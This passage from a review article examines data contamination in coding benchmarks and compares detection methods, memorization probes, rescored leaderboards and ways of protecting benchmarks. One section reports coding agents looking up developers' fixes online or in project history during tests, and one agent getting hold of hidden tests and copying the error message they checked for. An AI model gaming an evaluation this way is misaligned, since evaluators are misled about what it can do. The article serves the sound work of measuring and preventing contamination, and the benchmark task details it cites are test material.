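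The formula also assumes that the queries are independent, but code within a project often follows the same patterns. If the 20 queries were 10 pairs of near-copies, and each pair always hit or missed together, the 6 hits would amount to 3 out of 10. Then p would be 0.07, above the usual limit of 0.05. BenchChecker reduces this problem by removing near-identical queries, but can't eliminate it.

In the second stage, which doesn't involve the model, BenchChecker strips comments from the fix and searches for similar code in the repository as it stood at the cut-off. If the result is unclear, it puts the code from the cut-off into the old buggy version and runs the benchmark's tests. If the tests pass, it treats this as evidence that the repository still contained an equivalent fix.

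Wu, He and colleagues report an AUC of around 0.9 for three open models, which they describe as trained on The Stack v2. But StarCoder and CodeGen2 were released before that dataset, so only the StarCoder2 results are based on the correct training data. For StarCoder2, BenchChecker identified 97.9% of the contaminated tasks in SWE-bench Verified and wrongly flagged 9.0% of the clean ones. On Defects4J it identified 74.6% and wrongly flagged 4.6%.

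Most false alarms in BenchChecker's first stage came from new repositories that contained older code. In the second stage, 87% of the misses were fixes that were in older copies of a project but no longer in the version at the cut-off. In the remaining misses, developers had reorganised the code too much for the tool to recognise the fix. BenchChecker also doesn't look for solutions in issue discussions or release notes.

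When Wu, He and colleagues applied the tool to closed models, its first stage classified every model as having trained on all the repositories in SWE-bench Verified and the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench. Whether a task counted as contaminated for these models therefore depended only on the project's history and the cut-off date. Those are good evidence that the fix was available, but they don't show that the model memorized it.

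### Asking the model what it remembers

A model's reasoning sometimes shows unprompted knowledge of a task's solution. OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, is to add a way to stop certain web forms from creating new records. The tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that there was an "`edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did add it in version 4.1. A model is very unlikely to guess both the name and the approximate version, so GPT-5.2 probably learned them from Django's code or release notes.

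To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, reference solution and tests, and up to 15 turns with each model. It could change its approach after each reply or write the opening words of the model's next answer. Another model judged how much new information about the task each reply contained.

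All three models reproduced details of some tasks or solutions, but the published examples aren't equally convincing:

- Gemini 3 Flash had only the ID of django-11099. It described the problem, which was that usernames could end with an invisible line break, and gave the right file, line numbers and correction. This is strong evidence, because an ID reveals nothing about the bug except the project's name.
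- Claude Opus 4.5 had the ID of an Astropy task and a short description of the change. It quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word. The fix deletes those lines, so they come from the old version of the project. The model could have learned them without ever seeing the fix.
- GPT-5.2 had the hint that Django "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". It proposed stopping if either the username or the password was missing.

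GPT-5.2's answer differs slightly from the reference solution, though OpenAI describes it as an exact match. The condition is the same, but the developers put it after the code that looks for a username under another name, such as an email address. GPT-5.2 put it before that code, so a site where people log in by email could reject valid users. The hint had also revealed half of the condition.

The hint shows the main risk of this method, that the questioner can give away the answer. GPT-5 had every solution and was prompting the other models to produce it. OpenAI had a second judge model check the strongest cases for leaked information, and people reviewed the examples it published. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks showed strong contamination, or what the procedure would find on tasks too new for the models to have seen. The nearest comparison is SWE-Bench Pro, where the same procedure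 found fewer and weaker cases, and no model produced a complete reference solution word for word.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, reduced this risk by having human questioners reveal only parts of each issue. They split each issue in SWE-bench Verified into small pieces, ordered from general to specific. They gave each model the task's ID and the first few pieces, then more in each round. After each round, people checked the answer for correct details the model had not yet been given.

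Every model showed evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled actual lines of the fix or details of the tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is more reliable, because the 65% apparently includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function. A programmer who knows Django could often do that from part of the issue. The researchers report this experiment only for SWE-bench Verified, so there are no figures for unseen tasks to compare these with.

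### Which file needs to change?

One way to avoid leading questions is to ask for something the prompt shouldn't reveal. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed to change. The models couldn't see the project's code or a list of its files.

Some issues give the answer away. One about scikit-learn includes the line `from sklearn import linear_model`, which reveals the folder. Liang and colleagues therefore also calculated the results without issues that contain file paths or import statements. These are the averages of the ten models' results in the paper's charts:

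| Source of the tasks | All issues | Without paths or imports |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| C# projects | 25.1% | 12.1% |

The best model, o3, named the right file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Liang and colleagues conclude that models remember particular SWE-bench tasks and are biased towards the projects those tasks come from. The evidence for the bias is weaker, because the models did no better on newer issues from the SWE-bench projects than on issues from projects such as NumPy and pandas, which they have surely seen too.

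Memorization may not explain the whole gap. OpenAI's reviewers removed vague issues from SWE-bench Verified, so the remaining issues may make the right file easier to identify. Newer issues may also concern files that did not exist when the models were trained.

In another test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that a fix had changed and asked models to write them again, given the issue, the functions' names and the rest of the file. They then measured what share of the five-token runs in each answer also appeared in the developers' version. For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on other projects.

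They also gave models only the code just before a fix and asked them to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed section exactly in 31.6% of the tasks, and o3-mini in 11.7%. These figures are harder to interpret because some fixes change a single predictable line and the researchers did not try this test on other benchmarks.

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, repeated the file test with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. For comparison, they used five Python projects from BeetleBox, a collection of bug reports, and SWE-rebench issues from January and September 2025. Claude 3.7 did as follows with only the issue text:

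| Source of the tasks | Named at least one right file | Named every right file |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.0% | 63.2% |
| BeetleBox | 44.6% | 12.0% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 38.5% | 19.3% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 30.0% | 8.0% |

The right-hand column, which Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasise, probably exaggerates the difference between the benchmarks. It shows the models doing up to six times better on SWE-bench Verified than on BeetleBox. The two measures give the same result when a fix changes only one file. Their results are close for SWE-bench Verified and far apart for BeetleBox, which suggests that BeetleBox fixes change more files and are therefore harder to get completely right. In the other column, the difference between the benchmarks is smaller but still large.

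When the models also received a list of the project's files, much of that gap disappeared. Claude 3.5 named at least one right file for 83.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 87.2% of the January issues from SWE-rebench. So the models could usually recognise a likely file in a newer task, but were much worse at recalling its path without the list. This is good evidence that they knew the SWE-bench projects, but weaker evidence that they had seen the fixes, since a model can learn Django's file names from any copy of Django.

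Researchers can also change details that a model might recognize. Chen and colleagues renamed files and functions, reordered code and reworded issues without changing the bugs. Success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified but held steady on issues from after the models' release. If the changes had made every task harder, success rates would probably have fallen on the newer issues too.

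### Why similar code proves little

The obvious test is to compare a model's fix with the reference solution, but correct solutions often look alike. One task from Flask, a Python tool for building websites, asks for a `ValueError` when a component called a blueprint has an empty name. The developers added two lines:

```python
if not name:
    raise ValueError("'name' may not be empty.")
```

A competent programmer who had never seen the fix would write almost the same thing.

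Low similarity between a model's code and the original fix doesn't rule out that the model memorized the fix. It may reproduce the idea but not the wording, or rewrite its first attempt many times while working as an agent.

Liang and colleagues also measured how closely each answer resembled the old, buggy code, to make the comparison more informative. The Claude models' answers were closer to the developers' fix on SWE-bench Verified, while most models' answers on newer issues were closer to the buggy version. The differences were only a few percentage points, and a correct answer will tend to be closer to the fix even if the model has never seen it.

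A model that shows no sign of remembering the answer may still have trained on it. It may have seen the fix too few times to recite it, need a different prompt to do so, or have been trained not to repeat long passages of its training data. A model can also benefit from what it remembers without reciting the fix, as GPT-5.2 did when it recalled the name `edit_only`.

Seeing a fix doesn't guarantee success either. Wu, He and colleagues found 30 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that all of the ten leading systems failed, even though the projects still contained the fixes at the models' training cut-offs. In 16 of these tasks, the most common mistake was changing the wrong part of the program. If those models had memorised the fixes, they did not connect them with the issues.

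## How much does prior exposure raise scores?

The surest way to measure the effect would be to train two copies of a model, one with the benchmark in its training data and one without, and compare their scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a similar experiment with maths and science questions. The researchers gave one copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, extra training on 15,000 clean examples. They trained another copy on 10,000 clean examples plus six whole benchmarks, repeated three times. The contaminated copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks and the clean copy 42.5%. The contaminated copy still solved only 40% of the problems from one maths contest in its training data, so a model can train on an answer three times and fail to produce it.

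Outsiders can't retrain the leading models, so they compare tasks that a model has probably seen with tasks that it probably hasn't. The two groups usually differ in difficulty as well, which confounds the comparison.

### Functions with and without public tests

Huang and colleagues compared two benchmarks. ULT contains the 3,909 functions for which they found no tests in The Stack v2, and PLT contains the functions with public tests. The functions in both benchmarks were public, so the comparison concerns only exposure to the tests.

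Every function has at least 10 independent paths through its code, a measure known as cyclomatic complexity. Twelve open models, all now old, wrote five tests for each function:

| Average over 12 models | ULT (no public tests found) | PLT (public tests found) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tests, according to the abstract | 41.32% | 47.07% |
| Correct tests, according to the results table | 12.57% | 44.45% |
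| Line coverage | 45.10% | 55.13% |
| Branch coverage | 30.22% | 40.07% |
| Mutation score | 40.21% | 50.80% |

The accuracy gap is 6 points in the abstract but 32 in the results table. The table's averages match its figures for the individual models, so the abstract is probably wrong.

The paper is also inconsistent about what PLT contains. The introduction describes it as only the functions with public tests, while the method section adds all of ULT to it. The mutation scores don't fit the second description. Huang and colleagues say they calculated PLT's scores on the 3,909 ULT functions plus 1,000 others. With one test per function, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 16.60% on ULT and 46.06% on PLT, so its average on the other 1,000 functions would have to be

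$$\frac{4909 \times 46.06 - 3909 \times 16.60}{1000} \approx 161\%$$

which is impossible.

Huang and colleagues attribute the gap between the benchmarks to memorised tests, but the functions in PLT may also be easier to test. The search for public tests matched function names, so a function called `merge` would go into PLT if anyone had published a `test_merge`, even for different code. PLT may therefore contain more functions with common names, which tend to do familiar things.

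The gap between PLT and ULT remains when the functions are equally complex. For functions with a complexity of 10 to 20, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B reached over 55% branch coverage on PLT and around 40% on ULT. But complexity is a poor control for difficulty. In the same paper, CodeLlama-7B covered close to 70% of branches on TestEval, a set of programming-contest problems, and less than 30% on ULT at equal complexity. Huang and colleagues attribute this much larger gap to ULT's harder functions. A difference in difficulty could also explain the smaller gap between ULT and PLT.

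Models' accuracy on ULT correlated more strongly with their general coding ability (0.79) than their accuracy on PLT did (0.52). With only 12 models, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

The advantage of about 10 points in coverage and mutation score thus combines the effects of exposure and any difference in difficulty, which the experiment can't separate.

### Rescored leaderboards

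Wu, He and colleagues used BenchChecker to remove the tasks that each model had probably seen, then recalculated scores from the public leaderboards of SWE-bench Verified and the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench. They report relative losses, so a fall from 50% to 40% would count as a 20% loss.

Their most striking result is for the SWE-bench Verified tasks that would take a developer one to four hours, where the ten leading entries lost 20% to 29% of their original success rate. But very few of these tasks were left. Trae with Doubao-Seed-Code had solved 19 of 42, and it solved 9 of the 25 that remained. At its original rate it would have solved about 11, so its 20% relative loss is a difference of about two tasks. The other nine entries add little independent confirmation, because they faced nearly the same tasks and seven of the ten used Claude 4 models.

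The remaining tasks are also harder on the whole. Tasks of one to four hours make up 8% of the full benchmark but 14% of the 174 tasks left for Doubao-Seed-Code. One can allow for this by calculating the score that an entry would get on the remaining tasks if its success rate at each level of difficulty stayed the same:

$$E = \sum_d \frac{n_d}{n}\, r_d$$

Here n_d is the number of remaining tasks at difficulty level d, n is the total number remaining, and r_d is the entry's success rate at that level on the full benchmark. For Doubao-Seed-Code, E is 76.3%. Its score fell from 78.8% to 74.7%, so the mix of difficulties accounts for 2.5 of the 4.1 points. The last column below gives the loss that remains after this adjustment, calculated from the paper's counts for the best entry with each model:

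| Model | Released | All 500 tasks | Remaining tasks | Relative loss | Loss in points | Adjusted loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 42.5% | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 47.2% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 13.9 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 42.0% | 26.4% | 37.2% | 15.6 | 12.7 |
| Doubao-Seed-Code | May 2025 | 78.8% | 74.7% | 5.2% | 4.1 | 1.6 |
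| Claude 4 | May 2025 | 76.8% | 70.1% | 8.7% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 10.3% | 7.4 | 4.3 |

Wu, He and colleagues conclude that the effect of contamination shrank from about 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025. The relative loss in scores did fall, though GPT-5's was twice that of the slightly older Doubao-Seed-Code. The decline is less clear when the loss is measured in points. GPT-4 lost fewer points than GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3, and its relative loss looks so large partly because it had solved few tasks to begin with.

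Scores fell more on Multi-SWE-bench, where the best entry, SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, dropped from 28.9% to 20.7%. Differences in labeled difficulty account for less than one point of this drop. But only 58 tasks remained, and the entry solved 12 of them, compared with the 16 its earlier rates would predict, so the drop again depends on a few tasks.

The tasks that remain aren't a random sample. More remained for the Claude 4 models (174) than for GPT-4 (132), although the newer models' training data extends later and should leave fewer. Most of the fixes date from before 2023, so a task counts as unseen by a newer model mainly if developers have since removed or rewritten the fix. Code that needs rewriting may be unusually complicated, in which case the losses exaggerate the effect of exposure. But a model may have trained on an older copy that still contained the fix, in which case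 the losses understate it.

### Tasks from before and after the cut-off

A model can't have trained on a fix written after its training data was collected, so researchers also compare its scores on old and new tasks. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites a reassuring early finding by SWE-bench's creators that difficulty was unrelated to the date of the fix. But the best model at that time resolved so few issues that there were almost no successes to compare.

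Later comparisons found large gaps between scores on SWE-bench Verified and scores on newer tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues ran the same models with the same simple agent on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025. The score of the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 dropped from 39.7% to 21.3%, Llama 3.3's from 18.1% to 11.2%, and Qwen2.5-72B's from 11.3% to 9.3%. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) found in *SWE-bench Goes Live!* that the OpenHands agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified but 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live, whose first release had 1,319 tasks from issues created since January 2024.

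Memory may not account for half of these models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, because filtering out vague and unfair tasks can double a score by itself. GPT-4o's best score roughly doubled when OpenAI's reviewers removed such tasks from the original SWE-bench, though the projects were the same and the tasks were no older. Neither of the newer benchmarks had such a review. Badertdinov and colleagues used a language model to judge whether tests were fair, and it agreed with human labels only 67% of the time. They acknowledge that some of their tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone, which would lower the scores.

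Scores also depend on the size of the fix. On SWE-bench-Live, OpenHands resolved 48% of the issues whose reference solution changed fewer than five lines in one file. The rate fell below 10% when the solution changed at least three files or more than 100 lines, and was zero for seven files or more. A fair comparison between two benchmarks therefore requires fixes of similar size.

Tasks within a single benchmark are easier to compare because researchers collected them in the same way. Zhang and colleagues divided SWE-bench-Live by issue date and found no clear trend in success rates between early 2024 and early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so its training data could include many of the earlier fixes but hardly any of the latest ones. If exposure had raised its score by 20 points, its success rate should have dropped sharply on the latest issues. Exposure could still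 matter more on SWE-benchVerified, because its older fixes have had years to spread through forks, copies and discussions.

Familiarity with the projects doesn't explain much of the gap either. On SWE-bench-Live, OpenHands resolved 23.0% of the issues from projects that also appear in SWE-bench and 18.9% of the others. The first group had only 216 tasks, so this difference could be due to chance. Even if the difference is real, OpenHands scored 20 points lower on new issues from familiar projects than on SWE-bench Verified.

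A more recent comparison used LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on issues that developers fixed after the models' release than on the full set from the most recent year. The numbers were small, and experts rejected every passing patch from one of the two agents. The researchers conclude that leakage had no substantial effect, and suggest that compiler bugs may be too hard for leakage to help much.

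Chen, Yang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence of a memory effect. When they rewrote tasks but kept the same bugs, success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points on SWE-bench Verified but did not fall on new issues. Selection can't explain the drop because the bugs were the same. The drop is probably the best available estimate of how much memory added to those models' scores, though it leaves out any knowledge that still helped after the rewrite.

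### When a model remembers what the tests require

Prior exposure can raise a model's score even when the model could solve the programming problem without it. Two models may write equally correct code for pylint-4551, but one passes because it memorized the name `get_annotation`, which the tests use, and the other fails.

This could matter a lot on SWE-bench Verified, because most of the 82 flawed tasks OpenAI found there have tests that require unstated details. Suppose two models write correct code for every task, but only one remembers all of those details. That model scores 100%, while the other scores 83.6% if it guesses none of the details and fails all 82 tasks. A real gap would be smaller, because models can guess some details and some of the flawed tests accept more than one solution.

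OpenAI reports evidence that models that saw the problems in training are more likely to solve them, because they have information needed to pass underspecified tests. It doesn't say how much more likely. Its main example is the `edit_only` task, one of the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, so that is the most that memory of them could have added to the model's score.

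Strict tests also distort comparisons between old and new benchmarks. A model may have memorized details, such as names, that an old benchmark's tests require but its task descriptions omit. It lacks those details on a new benchmark, so some of its correct answers fail. The drop in its score then overstates how much of its earlier success depended on having memorized the fixes themselves. Adding the missing details to the task descriptions reduces this problem, because a model then gains nothing from having memorized them.

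### Looking up the answer during the test

Coding agents can also find an answer they didn't see in training. An agent with access to the internet or a project's later history may come across the developers' fix while it works. Choosing tasks from after the training cut-off doesn't prevent this, because a fix from last week may already be public when the evaluation begins.

In June 2026, Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, measured how often Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved known fixes on SWE-Bench Pro, as Jain describes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An AI auditor read the records of 731 attempts at the model's highest effort setting and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Most had found it on the public web, and a smaller number in the project's history.

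Cursor then repeated the tests with the later history removed and internet access restricted:

| Model | With access | With access restricted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |

Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than one point. Jain concludes that newer models exploit this kind of access far more often, although OpenAI's models generally had smaller gaps. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark in several programming languages, Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 points at its highest effort setting but only 3.8 at a lower one.

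Retrieved fixes accounted for 63% of Opus 4.8's 87.1% score, or about 55 points, but the score fell by only 14 points when the model could no longer retrieve them. It could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix. The 14-point drop is therefore a better measure than the 63% of how much retrieval raised the score.

Even the 14-point figure is approximate. The restrictions may have blocked legitimate help, such as documentation, and Jain notes that the gaps depend on the instructions given to the agent. Cursor also doesn't report how often its auditor was wrong. The company has an interest in the result because it promotes its own private benchmark, but it published a larger gap for its own model than for any competitor's.

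Restricting access doesn't remove what a model learned in training, so Opus 4.8's score of 73.0% may still include fixes it remembered. A model can also look up an unstated detail as well as remember it. In one case Jain describes, an agent got hold of the hidden tests and copied the exact error message the tests checked for.

Other evaluators have found the same problem. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that agents found later versions of the code while working on SWE-bench Verified. It also describes tests by Scale AI in which blocking a website that hosted many benchmarks lowered models' performance by about 15%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from project histories. The Center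 for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes restrictions similar to Cursor's.

These findings make it harder to interpret the rapid rise in SWE-Bench Pro scores that OpenAI reported. Some of that rise may have come from agents getting better at finding existing fixes. Comparisons between old and new tasks can also mislead. If an agent can look up the fixes for both, it may score equally high on both, and researchers could wrongly conclude that training exposure had no effect.

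## What protects a benchmark from leakage, and at what cost?

Evaluators can stop an agent from looking up answers during a test by cutting off its access to them. The Center for AI Safety replaces the history of each SWE-Bench Pro project with a single commit and blocks five GitHub addresses, though it warns that more capable models may find ways around these restrictions.

Answers in the training data are harder to deal with, because evaluators don't control what companies collect. Evaluators can pick tasks that a model is unlikely to have seen, keep tasks secret, or alter them so that memorization helps less. With most of these measures, they lose something that made mined benchmarks attractive, such as realistic tasks, a large number of tasks, or results that anyone can check.

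### Using code newer than the model

RealBench, a benchmark by Li, Deng and colleagues, uses 61 repositories dated between December 2024 and May 2025. A model must write each repository in full from a description of the program and diagrams of its design. The best of six models passed 19.39% of the tests on average. Writing a whole program is harder than most benchmark tasks, so the low score isn't evidence that the dates prevented leakage.

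The dates also give only partial protection. Li, Deng and colleagues say only that the repositories are newer than most models' cut-offs. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the six models, came out in May 2025, so its training data may include some of the earlier repositories. New repositories can also contain old code, as the RepoBench results showed. Models trained since mid-2025 may have seen all 61 repositories.

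The tests that programmers wrote for RealBench cover 91% of the lines in the smallest programs, but only 74% in programs of 1,000 to 2,000 lines.

SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live keep adding recent issues instead. These come with the project's own tests, though agents now write a growing share of those. Each batch can be small. The March 2026 part of SWE-rebench has 110 tasks, and for a model that solves half of them the margin of error is

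$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{110}} \approx 0.09$$

or 9 percentage points either way.

Every renewal also breaks the comparison with earlier scores. Suppose a model solves 50% of the January tasks and its successor solves 55% of the July tasks. The successor may be better, or the July tasks may be easier. To find out, evaluators have to run the older model on the July tasks, which costs money and works only if its maker still offers it. Running the successor on the January tasks instead would be unreliable, because it may have trained on them. If the benchmark's name includes a date, readers can at least see which scores not to mix. The dataset for Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), for instance, has "v2026.06" in its name.

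### Leaving out known training data

If a model's training data is public, evaluators can drop every repository that appears in it. Cordeiro and colleagues did this for StarCoder2 and lost more than half of the Methods2Test projects. Benchmarks built from well-known projects would lose even more. The Stack v2 contains every repository in SWE-bench Verified, so this rule would leave no tasks. Dropping only the tasks whose fixes are in the dataset would leave about 105 of the 500.

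This works only if evaluators can search all of a model's training data, and many companies disclose just part of it, as Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report*.

### Relying on copyleft licences

*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) takes its public tasks only from projects with the GPL or another copyleft licence. The paper argues that companies are unlikely to include such code in commercial training data because the licences create legal barriers to doing so.

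A licence protects a benchmark only if companies leave the licensed code out of their training data, because it can't stop anyone from downloading the code. BigCode excluded copyleft code from The Stack v2 but kept files with no licence, so copyleft code could still get in if somebody had copied it without its licence notice.

The licences evidently didn't keep everything out of training data. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) quotes a note that OpenAI attached to GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score in April 2026, seven months after the benchmark appeared: "labs have noted evidence of memorization." Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. In its own probes, OpenAI had found weaker signs of memorization on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified. The licences may explain part of that difference, but so may age, since SWE-Bench Pro is about two years newer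 than the original SWE-bench.

The rule narrows the choice of software by excluding projects with permissive licences, such as Django, Flask and scikit-learn. It also does not improve the quality of the tests, and OpenAI's audit found about 30% of the public tasks broken.

### Using private code

SWE-Bench Pro also has tasks from private repositories bought from startups. No company could have collected this code from the web unless somebody leaked it before the sale. The tasks are also realistic, since a lot of professional programming happens in code that companies never publish.

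The drawback of a private benchmark is that outsiders can't check the results. They can't rerun the model, read a test to see whether it was fair, or search public code for the answer. By contrast, anyone can download the 731 tasks in the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, although they take up 2.3 terabytes. OpenAI reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4 on these tasks, and the Center for AI Safety got 54.7% when it ran them with OpenAI's Codex agent.

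Readers then have to trust the owner, who may also be selling the model. Ganhotra gives the example of "Expert-SWE (Internal)", an OpenAI benchmark on which the company reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5. The announcement didn't describe the tasks or how OpenAI had vetted them, and gave no scores for other companies' models.

Private tasks may not stay private. To test a closed model, evaluators usually have to send each task to the developer's servers, and they can't verify that the developer won't train on it.

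### Hiding or marking the tests

Evaluators can't hide tests that are already public. Huang and colleagues therefore limited the ULT benchmark to functions without known public tests, though it isn't clear how much this helps, because such functions may also be harder to test. The restriction leaves no developer-written tests to use as a standard, so ULT relies on coverage and mutation scores.

When evaluators write new tests for a benchmark, they can keep them on a server that runs each submission and returns only a score. Hiding the tests would stop a model from memorising details in the test file, such as the name `get_annotation`, but it would also prevent outsiders from noticing that a test unfairly requires that name.

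Leaving the tests out of the prompt is a much weaker protection. *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,800 code-completion tasks that three language models wrote based on how developers use code-completion tools. The evaluated models couldn't see the test assertions, but the benchmark is public, so later models can train on it.

A marker string, or canary string, is a long random code that evaluators put in each file of a benchmark. A company can search its training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably trained on at least one of these files. Evaluators can also publish the benchmark in an encrypted archive with the password beside it, so that people can open it but software that collects text from the web normally can't read the contents.

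Both measures take almost no effort and leave the tasks unchanged. Markers work only if companies look for them, and a password no longer protects the tasks once somebody posts a decrypted copy. Neither measure protects the original repository. If the shop's `discount` fix became a benchmark task, the benchmark's copy would carry a marker, but the shop's own `Basket.java` would not. *A Natural Experiment on LLM Data Contamination in Code Generation* lists canary strings among "partial attempts" to deal with contamination. They are more useful for material that exists only in the benchmark, such as added tests or a rewritten task description.

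### Rewriting the code and the issue

Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised the tasks in SWE-bench Verified by changing the wording, names and order, and by rewriting the code near each fix without changing what it does. They also measured the effect of each change separately.

The new names are consistent throughout a project. If Django's `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, for example, "Query" becomes "Ledger" in other names too. The agent sees only the new names. When it runs a command, a translator restores the real names, so the project and its tests still work.

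Renaming had by far the largest effect. These are the changes in success rate, in percentage points:

| What changed | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the issue | 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Names | −7.4 | −6.4 | −6.0 |
| Order of the code | −1.6 | −3.4 | −0.8 |
| Code near the fix | −1.2 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| All four | −8.4 | −11.2 | −6.0 |

Evaluators who only reword the issue therefore gain very little. A model can apparently still recognise the project from its names.

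Memory may not explain the whole drop. `LedgerSuite` is a less informative class name than `QuerySet`, even to a programmer who has never seen Django, so some of the drop could come from the names themselves. Scores held steady on newer issues, but that result comes from a single model, GPT-5.4-mini, which solved only 19 of 110 tasks both with and without the disguise. The same model lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified. A similar loss on the newer issues would be only about five tasks, which chance variation could mask.

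The method keeps the developers' tests and all the tasks, and a new random seed produces a new set of names, so a model can't rely on having memorised one disguised version. It may still have memorised the idea behind a fix. The method also takes more computation, because agents had to process 2.4 to 3.6 times as much text. In one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

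### Writing new tasks

The most direct way to keep an answer out of training data is to ask for a change that nobody has published. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), engineers wrote 100 such tasks for projects they knew well. They could not use a bug that somebody had already fixed in public, and they could not use AI to come up with the task or the reference solution. One task was to add a new output format to a compiler called CirC, and all seven models tested scored under 3% on it.

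Mined tests are usually required to accept only one correct solution, the developers' own. The ExpertCrowd team also checked its tests against a second correct solution in 35 tasks and against a deliberate cheat in 30. But *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that tasks written by experts often contain unstated assumptions and brittle grading that human checks don't reliably catch.

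The work is also slow and wasteful. Thirty-nine engineers contributed tasks, but the final 100 came from only 17 of them. With so few tasks, the models' scores have margins of error of 3.3 to 5.5 points. The team also chose tasks that current models found difficult, so the best score, 67.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, is weak evidence of how often the model succeeds at ordinary work. No maintainer has merged the reference solutions, so they lack one of the checks that mined code has passed.

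New tasks don't remove all the benefit of training exposure. Vrdoljak and colleagues acknowledge that the projects themselves are probably in the training data.

The team published 24 tasks and kept 76 private, which lets outsiders inspect a sample. If the two groups are equally difficult, a later model that does much better on the public tasks has probably seen them. But only a large leak would stand out. Opus 5.5's margin of error on all 100 tasks is 4.7 points. With the same spread of scores, it would be about 9.6 points for 24 tasks and 5.4 for 76, so the gap would have to exceed

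$$\sqrt{9.6^2 + 5.4^2} \approx 11$$

points before one could rule out chance.

### Measures that do little

Some researchers instruct the model to ignore everything it has learned about a project. In *Generating Project-Specific Test Cases with Requirement Validation Intention*, Qi, Lin and colleagues (2025) had models write tests for 12 Java projects. They added this instruction when a model could produce something close to a developer's test from little more than the project's name.

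An instruction doesn't remove anything from a model, and Qi and colleagues report no comparison with and without it. They say the model stopped using names that weren't in the prompt, but give no figures. They also point to low textual overlap with the developers' tests. On CodeBLEU, their system with OpenAI's o1-mini scored 42 out of 100, while an older model they had trained on the same projects scored 73.

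The paper's results show why low overlap is weak evidence against leakage. The system's tests looked slightly more like the developers' tests with DeepSeek-V3.2, which had a similarity score of 47, than with o1-mini. But the o1-mini tests were much closer to the developers' tests in which artificial faults they detected. Of the faults that either the generated test or the developer's test caught, both caught 76% with o1-mini and 55% with DeepSeek. A model can evidently write a test that catches most of the same faults in different words, whether or not it remembers the original.

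Comparing new tasks with existing benchmarks is also of limited use. Vrdoljak and colleagues checked their tasks against 499,647 records from 93 datasets, and the DevBench team removed 41 of its 2,052 candidates as near-duplicates. These checks prevent a benchmark from accidentally reusing a known task, but they would not find an answer in a repository that belongs to no benchmark.

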